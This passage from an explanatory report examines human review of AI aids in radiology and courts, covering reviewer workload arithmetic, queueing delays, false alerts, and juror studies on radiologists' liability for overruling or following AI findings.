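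A framework presented at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in late 2026 comes closer to an uncertainty flag. It sorts the AI's results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*). Radiologists detected 61.7% of cancers unaided, 73.3% with standard AI and 93% or 95% with the framework (Hall gives both figures). Specificity and overall discrimination did not differ significantly, so part of the gain may have come from radiologists being more willing to call a scan suspicious rather than better at recognising cancer.

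The test cases must also have included far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Without the AI, only 66.4% of the scans that radiologists cleared were free of cancer. In a screening population, that figure would be above 99% even if radiologists missed the same share of cancers. The researchers called for larger studies. The framework also leaves uncertain scans with the same radiologist, so it does not test whether a second reader would help.

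### Reviewer capacity

A transfer rule creates work for someone, and the amount is easy to calculate:

Review hours needed = cases per day × flag rate × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose an aid handles 400 cases a day and flags 10% of them, and each review takes 9 minutes. The 40 flags need 6 hours of review, which one person with 7.5 hours available can manage. If the flag rate doubles to 20%, the 80 flags need 12 hours. The reviewer can either spend only 5.6 minutes on each flag or fully review 50 and leave 30 unread. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the same point with a general formula and notes that the chance of finding an error falls either way.

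Reviewers can therefore catch fewer errors when they receive more flags. Suppose 30% of the original 40 flags mark real errors, but only 10% of the extra 40 do, because the designer lowered the threshold for flagging. Suppose also that a full review finds 80% of errors and a shortened one finds 55%. On average, full reviews of the original 40 flags would catch 9.6 errors, while shortened reviews of all 80 would catch 8.8.

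| What the reviewer does | Errors present in all flags | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews 40 flags for 9 minutes each | 12 | 9.6 |
| Reviews 80 flags for 5.6 minutes each | 16 | 8.8 |
| Reviews 50 of 80 flags, chosen at random, for 9 minutes each | 16 | 8.0 |
| Reviews the 50 most doubtful of 80 flags for 9 minutes each | 16 | 10.4 |

Doubling the number of flags helps only if the reviewer starts with the most doubtful cases or if shortened reviews still find more than 60% of errors.

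Delays can become a problem even before the reviewer runs out of time. If flags arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

Average wait = review time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

With 40 flags a day, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and a case waits 36 minutes on average. With 45 flags, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to 81 minutes. The longer wait may not matter for a loan application, but it could for a suspected stroke.

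Reviewers may check less when the queue is long. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at each AI draft and decides whether it looks risky enough to check. Checking one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so when the queue is long, a draft has to look riskier before the modeled reviewer checks it. A reviewer could therefore skip a flagged case on a busy day that they would have checked carefully on a quiet one.

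Reviewers can have far less time than they need. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles courts in which the defendant had not responded. The court's attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case, while trained law students took 14.1 minutes. At the attorneys' pace, reviewing 30,000 cases a year takes 2,000 hours; at the students' pace, it would take about 7,050. In a sample of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

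One AI aid flags requirements without enough supporting evidence and cites the relevant passages, leaving the decision to attorneys and judges. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the aid were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. But with that speedup, a 14.1-minute review would still take more than 10 minutes, so the aid alone would not make thorough review possible in the time the court has.

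False flags also use up reviewers' time. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. Of these, 33.8% agreed that the extra time they spent on its false alerts outweighed its benefits.

### Authority and legal risk

Someone who can overrule an aid may be blamed for doing so. Only 3.1% of radiologists in the survey said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, but juries may judge radiologists harshly for going against it.

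*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 2026) describes a 2025 *NEJM AI* study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case when the account did not mention AI. That share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality.

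AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who learned that half of the AI's abnormal findings were false were more lenient toward the radiologist. An uncertainty flag on the finding might have a similar effect, but the study did not test one. A flag could also hurt the radiologist's defence by showing that they had been warned to look again.

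In every version of these cases, the radiologist was wrong and the patient was harmed, so the study shows how jurors judge a mistaken disagreement, not how often disagreeing leads to a lawsuit. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, worries that doctors will order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. If they ordered tests after every flag, even flags they correctly judged to be false would add to costs and patients' anxiety.

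Radiologists may reduce their legal risk by reading a scan twice, first without the AI and then with it. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which a radiologist again overruled an AI that had correctly found a brain bleed. About 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. However, the extra reading takes time, and the experiment measured blame rather than accuracy. In the veterinary study described earlier, radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to follow it even when it was right.

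Legal risk also depends on what the AI recommends. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought the doctor more reasonable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. On a seven-point scale, US adults rated the doctor 5.45 for accepting it and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the doctor got similar ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice.

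A doctor who rejected the standard advice was probably rated lower partly because the doctor then gave a nonstandard dose. But if standard care were all that mattered, a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice should have been rated higher than one who followed it. Their ratings were similar, which suggests that the AI's support gave some protection to the doctor who followed its advice.

In the prescribing survey, LaRocco and colleagues found that clinicians held AI companies, regulators and health systems more responsible for a harmful prescription, on average, than individuals, even when a clinician had reviewed and approved it. But the average for individuals combined the clinician with the patient, whom respondents hardly blamed, so the comparison does not show that they thought organisations more responsible than the clinician who approved the drug.

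In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products harm patients despite being used as intended. The association also wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Hospitals also decide how many flagged cases each doctor receives and how long the doctor has to review them, so a doctor may be blamed for a rushed review that the hospital's staffing made likely.
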